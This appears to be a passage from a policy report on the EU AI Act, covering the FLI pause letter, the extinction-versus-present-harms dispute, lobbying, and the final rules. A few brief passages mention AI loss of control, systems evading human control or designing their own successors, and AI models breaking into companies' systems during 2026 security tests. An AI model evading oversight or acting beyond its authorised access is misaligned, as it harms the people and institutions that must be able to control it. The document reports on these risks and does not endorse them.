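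The digital-rights groups saw a duty on developers as a way to hold powerful companies accountable. An open letter coordinated by EDRi in November 2021 and quoted by Computer Weekly warned that AI systems "exacerbate structural imbalances of power", often at the expense of the most marginalised people. The April brief applied this idea to the AI industry itself, where a developer could make money from every product built on its model while leaving each customer to deal with the consequences.

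FLI was more worried that developers did not know what their models could do. In its May paper, it noted that GPT-3, trained to process ordinary language, had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. If models can gain abilities nobody intended, a regulator can learn little about what a model might do from its intended purpose. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, gave Politico present-day examples of harm, including aircraft crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and warned that "as these systems become more powerful, harms might become worse".

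The two reasons support the same duty in Mozilla's hiring case, but not always elsewhere. A cloud company might sell a statistical model that customers can adapt to allocate welfare benefits. Nobody would expect it to develop surprising abilities, so FLI's concern would hardly apply. The April brief specifically called for covering "mundane" models like this, because a mistake could cost many people their income. If a laboratory instead trained a far more capable model and tested it internally without selling it, the digital-rights groups would have few affected people to represent, while an existential-risk group might consider this the most dangerous stage.

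A broad law could satisfy both concerns by covering everyday and advanced models alike. Once negotiators wanted to limit the number of companies affected, they would have to choose whether to regulate models based on how widely they were used or how capable they were. Neither the letter nor the brief contained an agreed position on that choice.

### FLI's influence and ChatGPT's

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity made general-purpose AI familiar to politicians. It could not have shaped the Council's position, which national ambassadors had agreed on 18 November. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed the gap after ChatGPT's release, but the Council had already been arguing about it for a year.

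FLI is a more plausible influence on the Council, though the evidence is thin. According to NEWS.am's summary, a Politico report said FLI's three-person Brussels team had shaped some of the law's most controversial parts, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, called the team pragmatic and praised its legal and technical knowledge. Zenner is a useful witness because he was an official who dealt with many lobbyists, but he praised FLI's competence without crediting it with any particular change.

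The drafts do not show whether FLI influenced the French text. France made developers responsible, as FLI wanted, but rejected FLI's definition and its demand for independent assessment. FLI's definition shared a long list of functions with the Council's drafts, from image recognition to translation, but FLI took that list from the Council, where Slovenia had used it in November 2021. The May paper may have come too late to prompt the new article, since it describes France as still considering where to put it, though FLI had been lobbying since the previous August and could have persuaded French officials earlier. Voss had also already proposed something similar in Parliament, ALLAI had made its own case, and several governments had sent comments. In its October newsletter, FLI claims only to have "advocated for this position" since the first draft.

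ChatGPT probably mattered more in Parliament, which had not yet agreed on a text. The Greens and the Left had proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists wanted to exempt general-purpose systems, and the liberal Renew group wanted to limit developers' duties to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. When Schyns published in February 2023, Parliament's working draft still set general-purpose AI aside for separate discussion, and Schyns thought members might postpone the question, as the Council had.

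Parliament instead wrote a new Article 28b for foundation models, according to a later Council of the EU note. Boine and Rolnick's explanation fits this change much better than it fits the Council's. Boine had helped FLI researchers write their 2022 definition, so she had little reason to understate FLI's role. FLI and the digital-rights groups had prepared arguments and a specific demand before most politicians were interested, which made it easier to act quickly. But they had made that demand to Parliament in October 2022, and the plan to postpone the question had still not been dropped four months later.

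## The public dispute over extinction risk and present harms (2023)

In March 2023, five months after joining digital-rights groups in a letter about general-purpose AI, FLI published its own letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within days, some researchers whose work FLI had cited objected. By November the dispute had reached a summit of governments. The critics' main charge was that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

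### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing centres, liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. The pause would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

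The signatories gave their reasons as four questions. Two were about propaganda and lost jobs, and the other two were about "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation. The signatories added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the foundation of Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, was a major donor to FLI. Max Tegmark replied that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

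The first footnote in FLI's letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, according to the Fox Business article *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

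They disagreed mainly about the cause of the danger. A summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A pause makes sense if the danger is a future system that nobody can control, but it does little for a badly paid data labeller or a wrongly accused benefits claimant, because companies and governments could keep using existing systems. The four wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also called FLI a "longtermist" organisation, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they linked this outlook to hopes of colonising space and creating "trillions of digital people".

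Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which would make it hard for laboratories to comply. She also called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom FLI had cited, shared its concern about existential threats but objected to its explanation of them. She had argued in her work that AI could already worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change, without reaching human-level intelligence.

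Tegmark answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved serious attention. The two sides were closer on remedies than their language suggested. *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), published by Data & Society, an American research institute that supported the critics, called for binding regulation instead of more industry self-regulation. FLI also wanted binding regulation, but treated the pause as the urgent step.

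### A sentence about extinction and a statement about harm

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike FLI's letter, which had called for laboratories to pause some of their work, the statement called for no specific action, so the head of a laboratory could sign it without changing any plans.

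This made critics more suspicious. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Hanna and Bender also dismissed the promises AI executives made to President Biden that summer as toothless.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) made a case that did not depend on the executives' motives. It argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do any harm that a rogue AI might do, and much earlier, so society should deal with such people first. This is a good argument about urgency, even if AI might one day escape control, but it does not settle how much preparation the later danger needs. Arresting people who misuse AI, for example, would do little to stop a system that nobody could switch off.

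The dispute also became personal. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas record the accusation that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. Bristow and colleagues also report that people worried about extinction complained that critics used insults instead of arguments, and that dealing only with bias might be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. How fair each complaint seems depends largely on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is.

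In June the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published its own statement. The conference's research community had produced the Gender Shades audit. The signatories said their work had long anticipated harm from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", and urged policymakers to use existing tools. According to VentureBeat, the first 150 or so signatories included two former White House advisers, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

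The FAccT statement did not mention extinction or attack people who feared it. Its signatories included Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, as well as Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and David Krueger, who all worked on existential risk. As with the brief on general-purpose AI that April, researchers worried about extinction supported a text about present harms. Gebru and Bender did not sign the extinction statement. Signing it would have meant acknowledging a danger they considered imaginary.

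### Bletchley and the letter from outside

The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not intend to downplay bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could deal with those better.

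Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event a "missed opportunity". They included Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and the Open Rights Group. Their examples of harm were people fired by an algorithm, refused a loan because of their postcode or watched by biometric cameras. They complained that the government had concentrated on remote dangers, and that it had included the companies building the technology but left out most of the workers and communities affected.

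Some participants were already trying to address both kinds of danger. On 25 October FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter proposing three US policies against current and future harms. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, described an elderly man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the EU mentioned bias, privacy and human rights as well as potentially catastrophic harm, but accepted no binding duties.

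### Does extinction talk reduce concern about present harms?

The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction combines four claims: that it displaces public concern, news coverage, government attention or money. An essay in Noema gave the usual explanation, that attention is limited and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. If so, focusing on extinction might draw attention away from mass surveillance, disinformation or the military misuse of AI.

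Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

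Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. If such headlines distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers. A dash marks a result that the paper does not report.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
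|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures for immediate harm is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of ten. Testing many hypotheses makes some striking results likely by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this. After the correction, the probability of a result at least that large by chance was 5.1 percent, just over the usual limit of 5 percent. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and asked every participant about every kind of harm. The two increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm remained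 statistically significant after the correction. So did the 0.18-point increase for immediate harms in Study 1, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. By February 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction risk, which might already have changed their views. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas someone deciding which petition to sign has to choose.

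A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose between messages. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

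This result is more believable because it was unwelcome to the researchers, who wanted the public to demand protection from AI's catastrophic risks. But it does not show that the digital-rights groups had the better message, because inequality, the theme closest to those groups' concerns, also did poorly. The survey measured which messages appealed to people, not whether hearing one message weakened another.

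Internet searches suggest that the events of 2023 drew little lasting public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the May statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. Since the public showed so little interest in regulating AI before then, talk of extinction can hardly have displaced much of it.

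### News coverage

The evidence on news coverage is much thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's analysis of British headlines about ChatGPT to support the claim that alarmist coverage often matches existential-risk themes. Media companies have an obvious reason to print such stories, since dramatic warnings attract readers. But the fact that they printed stories about extinction does not show that those stories replaced other coverage.

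The answer also depends on whether one measures the number of articles about present harms or their share of AI coverage, and either measure is reasonable. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI in one year, 40 of them about bias and surveillance. The next year it publishes 400, of which 80 are about bias and surveillance and 120 about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 40 to 20 percent, but the number has doubled.

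The dispute also created coverage of present harms. Because FLI had cited "Stochastic Parrots", Reuters and Fox Business reported its authors' objections to a wide audience. The critics may not have gained overall, since the same reporters might otherwise have written about welfare algorithms, but the coverage is a reason to doubt that attention to one danger always reduces attention to the other.

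### Government attention

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for the critics. Three of the four discussions of risk on the first day were about misuse of the most capable models, unpredictable jumps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, including those on democracy, human rights and fairness. *Big bang, low bar* points out that discussion of existential risk had also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit.

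Extinction risk dominated the Bletchley summit, an important meeting that made no law, but the record elsewhere gives less support to the claim that it displaced present harms. Two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as the largest models. The EU had proposed its banned practices and high-risk list in 2021, and they stayed in the negotiations despite the talk of extinction. In Britain, the House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

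The experiments on individuals cannot settle whether attention to extinction risk takes institutions' attention away from present harms. A person can worry about both a biased hiring tool and a rogue AI without worrying less about either, but institutions have limited budgets, staff and time. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, six remain for everything else. But concern about extinction might instead persuade the committee to add four days of hearings, leaving the time for other issues unchanged. Determining which happened requires records of what institutions did before and after extinction risk gained attention, and some estimate of what they would have done otherwise.

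Public opinion may not even determine the agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters do not consider an issue important, elites and institutions have most influence over policy. In 2025 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Most people could therefore care more about present harms while a few officials planned a summit on a different subject. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

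### Whether the companies benefited

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in November 2023 that talk of extinction had helped executives of large technology companies get meetings with senior politicians, and had let the companies look responsible by making voluntary promises about the distant future. According to Bristow and colleagues, warnings of enormous power also advertise the product and attract investors, and complicated safety rules may be easier for a large company to follow than for a small competitor.

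The companies had access to EU policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society. Industry's share of the AI meetings registered by members of the European Parliament rose to about two-thirds that year. These figures show who attended, but not whether anyone discussed extinction. ChatGPT's success and the EU's nearly finished AI law would explain the increase just as well as talk of extinction would.

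The companies' requests are more revealing. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat, and within days he had signed the statement on extinction. Later that year Microsoft asked governments to exempt models not on the market and to remove references to independent experts from the draft law. Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier of duties for the most capable models.

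Existential-risk groups wanted those duties. FLI had asked for independent assessment of general-purpose systems in 2022, and a pause would have set back the leading laboratories more than anyone else. A campaign designed to protect those companies would probably not have asked governments to stop them from training their next models. The accusation of using a distant danger to avoid present rules therefore fits some executives much better than it fits FLI, although a sincere campaigner can still help a company by making its products sound powerful.

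Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had signed the FAccT statement in June, suggested in TIME that the same rules could serve both sides. They argued that independent audits, which had already found bias in facial analysis, could also catch a system evading human control. Both groups would have a reason to support a shared audit law, though it would still leave open what auditors should look for first.

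### Money

Critics also feared losing donors to the wealthy funders of existential-risk work. Grants made in 2023 do not show an immediate loss. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. In its previous round, in 2021, it had given them $570,000 over five years and $1 million over three, respectively. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

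The totals cover only a few well-known organisations. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, so a change in donors' priorities might have appeared only later. The totals also do not show what the groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and some of the new money may even have been a response to the dispute. Existential-risk groups could have displaced this funding only if their donors had been willing to pay for work on welfare algorithms instead, and many of those donors probably were not.

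### What "speculative" meant in 2023

The critics, who could point to thousands of people harmed by automated decisions, called extinction risk speculative because FLI had mostly arguments about systems that did not exist. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeated the judgement as late as November 2025, calling the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of economic power. Part of the argument was that people still controlled every important step in improving AI.

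By July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies were warning about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" development, though they did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that many signatories did not want a pause.

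The same year, AI models broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests. There were now small-scale cases of loss of control, with known dates, affected companies, and developers who could be asked to explain what had happened. Nobody died, and the incidents do not show that extinction is likely.

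## What each side won and lost in the AI Act (June 2023 onwards)

While researchers and campaigners argued in the press about extinction, the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the trilogue began that evening. In December the negotiators agreed to ban some uses of AI and to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The bans and duties now apply, but in 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools and welfare scores.

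### Parliament's position and the NGOs' list

Digital-rights groups came closest to getting what they wanted in Parliament's text. It would have banned live remote biometric identification in public places, by companies as well as police, along with much predictive policing and emotion recognition. It required users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, a requirement the Commission had not proposed. It also required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, rights, democracy and the environment and, if their models generated text or images, to summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

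In March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Parliament dropped this idea from the text it adopted, and Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that the text covered foundation models only "to a limited extent".

That summer 150 organisations sent the negotiators their demands, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*. The full text, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, makes 18 demands. Eight concern accountability and redress, eight concern surveillance by police, border and security agencies, and two ask for loopholes to be removed. Only one of those two is about general-purpose AI.

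All eight digital-rights and civil-liberties groups that had signed the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI also signed this statement, but the letter's other two signatories, FLI and The Future Society, did not. The organisers may never have asked them, but an existential-risk group also had little reason to join, since most of the statement's demands dealt with matters such as profiling at borders. The earlier alliance had covered only one demand, which was now a small part of the digital-rights groups' programme.

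### What the lobbying counts can show

Companies had far more access to the negotiators than civil society groups did. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies. Google alone had ten, almost as many as all civil society groups together. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI by 12 October, 185 of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society.

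Corporate Europe Observatory compiled these figures from public records, so others can check them, but it had also signed the NGO statement. The counts stop before the final negotiations. They rely on politicians' descriptions of their meetings, so they would miss a conversation about AI at a meeting on "digital policy". For most of that year, many members of Parliament did not have to register their meetings. The counts also leave out lobbying of national governments, which proved decisive on several points.

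A high number of meetings does not mean success either. Some 225 of the 277 registered meetings took place before Parliament's vote in June, and Parliament then adopted the text that digital-rights groups liked best.

The companies' own papers are better evidence of what they wanted. Meta sent governments a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' own, with columns for the three institutions' positions and a fourth, which Meta filled with its own wording. Microsoft had inside information. Its paper of 13 October 2023 argued for regulating only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them.

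Such requests had mixed results in the final Act. Google wanted the special tier removed, but it stayed. Microsoft wanted references to independent experts removed, and the Act lets developers test their own models. The US government had also asked for weaker rules on independent experts, so this outcome cannot be credited to Microsoft alone. Microsoft also got much of the exemption it wanted for models not on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Existential-risk groups might consider this pre-market stage the most dangerous.

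### Three governments against rules for models

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct for developers, which would at first carry no penalties. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

The three governments wanted European companies to catch up with American ones. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded that May, had raised €105 million within four weeks, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, told a meeting of the three countries that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

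A fixed compliance cost hurts a small company more than it hurts Google, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the basic duties light. It is a weaker argument against special duties for the most capable models. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would be in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

Digital-rights and existential-risk groups both opposed the exemption, for different reasons. The NGO statement had asked for clear duties on developers so that smaller companies and users would not "bear the brunt". FLI campaigned against leaving the most powerful models to self-regulation. Their opposition may have encouraged Parliament to hold out, but Parliament had its own reasons. The rules for models were its main response to ChatGPT, and it could refuse to pass a law without them. With European elections due in June 2024, a government that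 blocked the deal also risked losing the whole Act. The three governments might therefore have lost even without the campaigners.

### The December deal

The last round began on 6 December 2023 and lasted almost three days. The negotiators dealt with models first and left police use of AI until the end. They had a deal by the early hours of 9 December. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

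Both sides criticised the result. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quotes an industry association's complaint that the text "largely departs from the sensible risk-based approach" of the Commission. Amnesty International thought that the failure to ban public face recognition outright set a devastating precedent, and Access Now later called the Act a failure for human rights. Dür found in trade policy that both sides have reasons to complain whatever the result, so comparing their demands with the text is more useful than relying on their reactions.

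| Demand in the NGO statement | Final Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live and later remote biometric identification by everyone | Article 5 bans live police use, with exceptions; Article 26 sets conditions for later use | Ban applies; conditions start in December 2027 |
| Ban all predictive policing | Article 5 bans predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality | Ban applies |
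| Ban emotion recognition | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban applies; duties for other uses start in December 2027 |
| Ban profiling and prediction in migration control | No specific ban; Annex III lists many uses as high-risk | Duties start in December 2027 |
| No exemption for national security | Article 2 exempts it | Unchanged |
| No self-assessment filter for high-risk systems | Article 6 has a filter, but not for systems that profile people | Filter starts in December 2027, with less to register |
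| Published impact assessment by every user of a high-risk system | Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Starts in December 2027, with simpler paperwork |
| Right to complain, including for organisations | Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a regulator | Applies |
| Right to information about decisions | Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions | Applies on paper, but depends on postponed rules |
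| Same rules for exported systems | Article 2 does not cover systems sold and used only abroad | Unchanged |
| Clear duties on developers of general-purpose AI | Articles 53 and 55 | Duties apply; the Commission can impose fines |

Only the demands for a right to complain and for duties on developers were largely met. But counting the demands met would understate what the digital-rights groups achieved, because they asked for complete bans and the Commission had initially proposed far less.

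### Police, borders and national security

The final rules on face recognition are a clear defeat compared with Parliament's full ban, though they look very different from other starting points. During the negotiations, Parliament considered accepting some live police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

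The final rule is a modest improvement on the Commission's 2021 proposal. The exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects remain, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows that police may look for suspects only in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Commission had proposed a three-year threshold and a list of 32 kinds of offence, and negotiators cut the list to 16. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and seek it within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions.

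Police can avoid most of these limits by waiting. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban covers live identification but not later searches of recordings. Suppose a camera films a protest on Saturday. Police generally may not identify the marchers as they pass, but on Monday they can run the recording through facial recognition software under the looser rules for high-risk systems. Those rules forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, so police could not list everyone who attended. They could look for a person suspected of damaging a shop, but would probably have to scan many innocent people's faces to find that person.

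The other bans on policing and biometrics are also partial. Police may not use personality traits or profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. They may use a score that also draws on objective facts linked to criminal activity, or software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, although such software can lead to the same concentration of police in poor districts. Employers may not use software to judge whether staff look bored, but border guards may use emotion recognition on travellers. The European Commission also lists a ban on sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, which partly meets another of the NGOs' demands.

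Migrants gained the least from the Act. It classifies lie detectors and risk assessments used at borders as high-risk, but keeps the register of these systems closed to the public. The national security exemption is broader still, because it applies to private companies as well as public agencies. It covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a police force could not claim it for software also used to investigate ordinary crime, but outsiders would find it hard to check what a secret system was for.

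Campaigners from countries where European companies sell AI systems gained nothing from the Act's rules on exports. A European firm can still sell schools abroad software that reads pupils' emotions, as long as nobody uses the software or its results in the EU.

### A company's own judgment of its risk

The Commission's proposal classed every system on the Annex III list as high-risk. Companies disliked this, and Uber called it "problematic" to include all AI used in employment. Parliament then proposed that a company could avoid the duties for high-risk systems by notifying the authorities that it believed its system posed no significant danger. The Commission later proposed fixed conditions for such exemptions, and companies would judge for themselves whether they met them.

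More than a hundred organisations objected that a company would "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. Parliament's lawyers agreed that the proposal gave companies too much discretion. The negotiators kept the filter but added an exception: a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. This exception protects many of the people the groups were most worried about. Software that only converts job applications to one file format can escape the duties, but software that rates the applicants cannot, and neither could the welfare office's fraud score.

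The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights has a larger gap. It covers the welfare office but not most private employers. The employer in Mozilla's example, whose language model wrote less favourable summaries of applicants with Muslim names, is therefore exempt. The NGOs had also wanted users to publish the full assessment and consult the people affected, but the Act requires neither.

A rejected applicant can complain to a regulator and, once the high-risk rules apply, ask the employer for an explanation. The Act gives the applicant no right to compensation. A companion law would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Applicants must therefore rely mainly on existing equality and data protection laws.

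### How 10²⁵ operations became the dividing line

The October 2022 letter left open whether a limited set of rules should target the most widely used models or the most capable ones. The negotiators mostly chose capability, and measured it indirectly by how much computing was used in training. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations.

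By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of word fragments it learns from. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling the training text raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the Commission.

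Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it and summarise the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. If a model is above the systemic-risk threshold, its developer must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

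The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to measure intelligence. It also suited the French government, because in December 2023 probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini were above it. But computing is a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, and extra work after the main training may make a model more capable. The Act therefore lets the Commission add models below the threshold, and it can consider their number of business users among other factors.

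FLI achieved part of what it had wanted since 2022. The final text defines general-purpose models by what they can do rather than what their developers intend, and developers of the most capable ones must keep checking for risks. FLI did not get an independent assessment before sale. The digital-rights groups got basic documentation for a wide range of general-purpose models, but the more demanding duties did not cover the "mundane" models of concern in the April 2023 brief. For example, a statistical model that helps to allocate benefits in a dozen countries would fall far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

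### Which results a coalition could have changed

Comparing drafts of the Act gives the best indication of where campaigners influenced it. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position of December 2022 included impact assessments, the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, or the ban on predicting individuals' crimes. Digital-rights groups had been asking for all three since 2021. Parliament added them, and governments then accepted a weaker version of each. The digital-rights coalition very likely made a difference, because its demands were early and specific, and neither industry nor most governments wanted these measures. However, some members of Parliament would have wanted them anyway, and data protection authorities had also asked for a ban on emotion recognition.

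It is less clear that the coalition won the right to complain, since the Council had already accepted one in 2022. ChatGPT and Parliament's determination could explain most of the result on general-purpose AI.

National governments decided the rules on policing, migration and national security. They run the police and border forces, and the Act could not pass without them. The coalition lost most of the argument on these issues, despite having Parliament's support and running its largest campaign on them. The self-assessment filter is the clearest evidence of industry's influence, because companies had asked for flexibility and the negotiators kept the filter despite a negative legal opinion. The exception for profiling was probably a concession to the filter's opponents.

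EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* values the acceptance of the principle that some uses of AI need a ban, which industry and conservative politicians had resisted. That principle was already in the Commission's proposal, but the list of bans grew from four to eight during the negotiations.

### Fundamental rights in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of developers' duties to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired one of the working groups.

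The dispute was about which systemic risks a company must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights onto an optional list. Digital-rights groups protested, Reporters Without Borders left the process, and several politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object.

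The drafters had a practical reason for the distinction. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, whereas discrimination often depends on what a customer does with the model, as in Mozilla's example. But the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights, and a voluntary code should not narrow a definition that Parliament and the Council agreed. Some kinds of bias are also easy enough to test in the model itself.

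The final version, published in July 2025, partly corrected this. It kept the four dangers that companies must assess, but companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They decide whether any they find are serious enough to count. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

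The largest developers had now promised to assess loss of control, which the Commission's expert group had reduced to a footnote in 2019. Discrimination, the danger behind much of the original law, had a less certain place. But the code is weaker than a formal standard. As EPRS explains, only harmonised standards give a company the legal presumption that it complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

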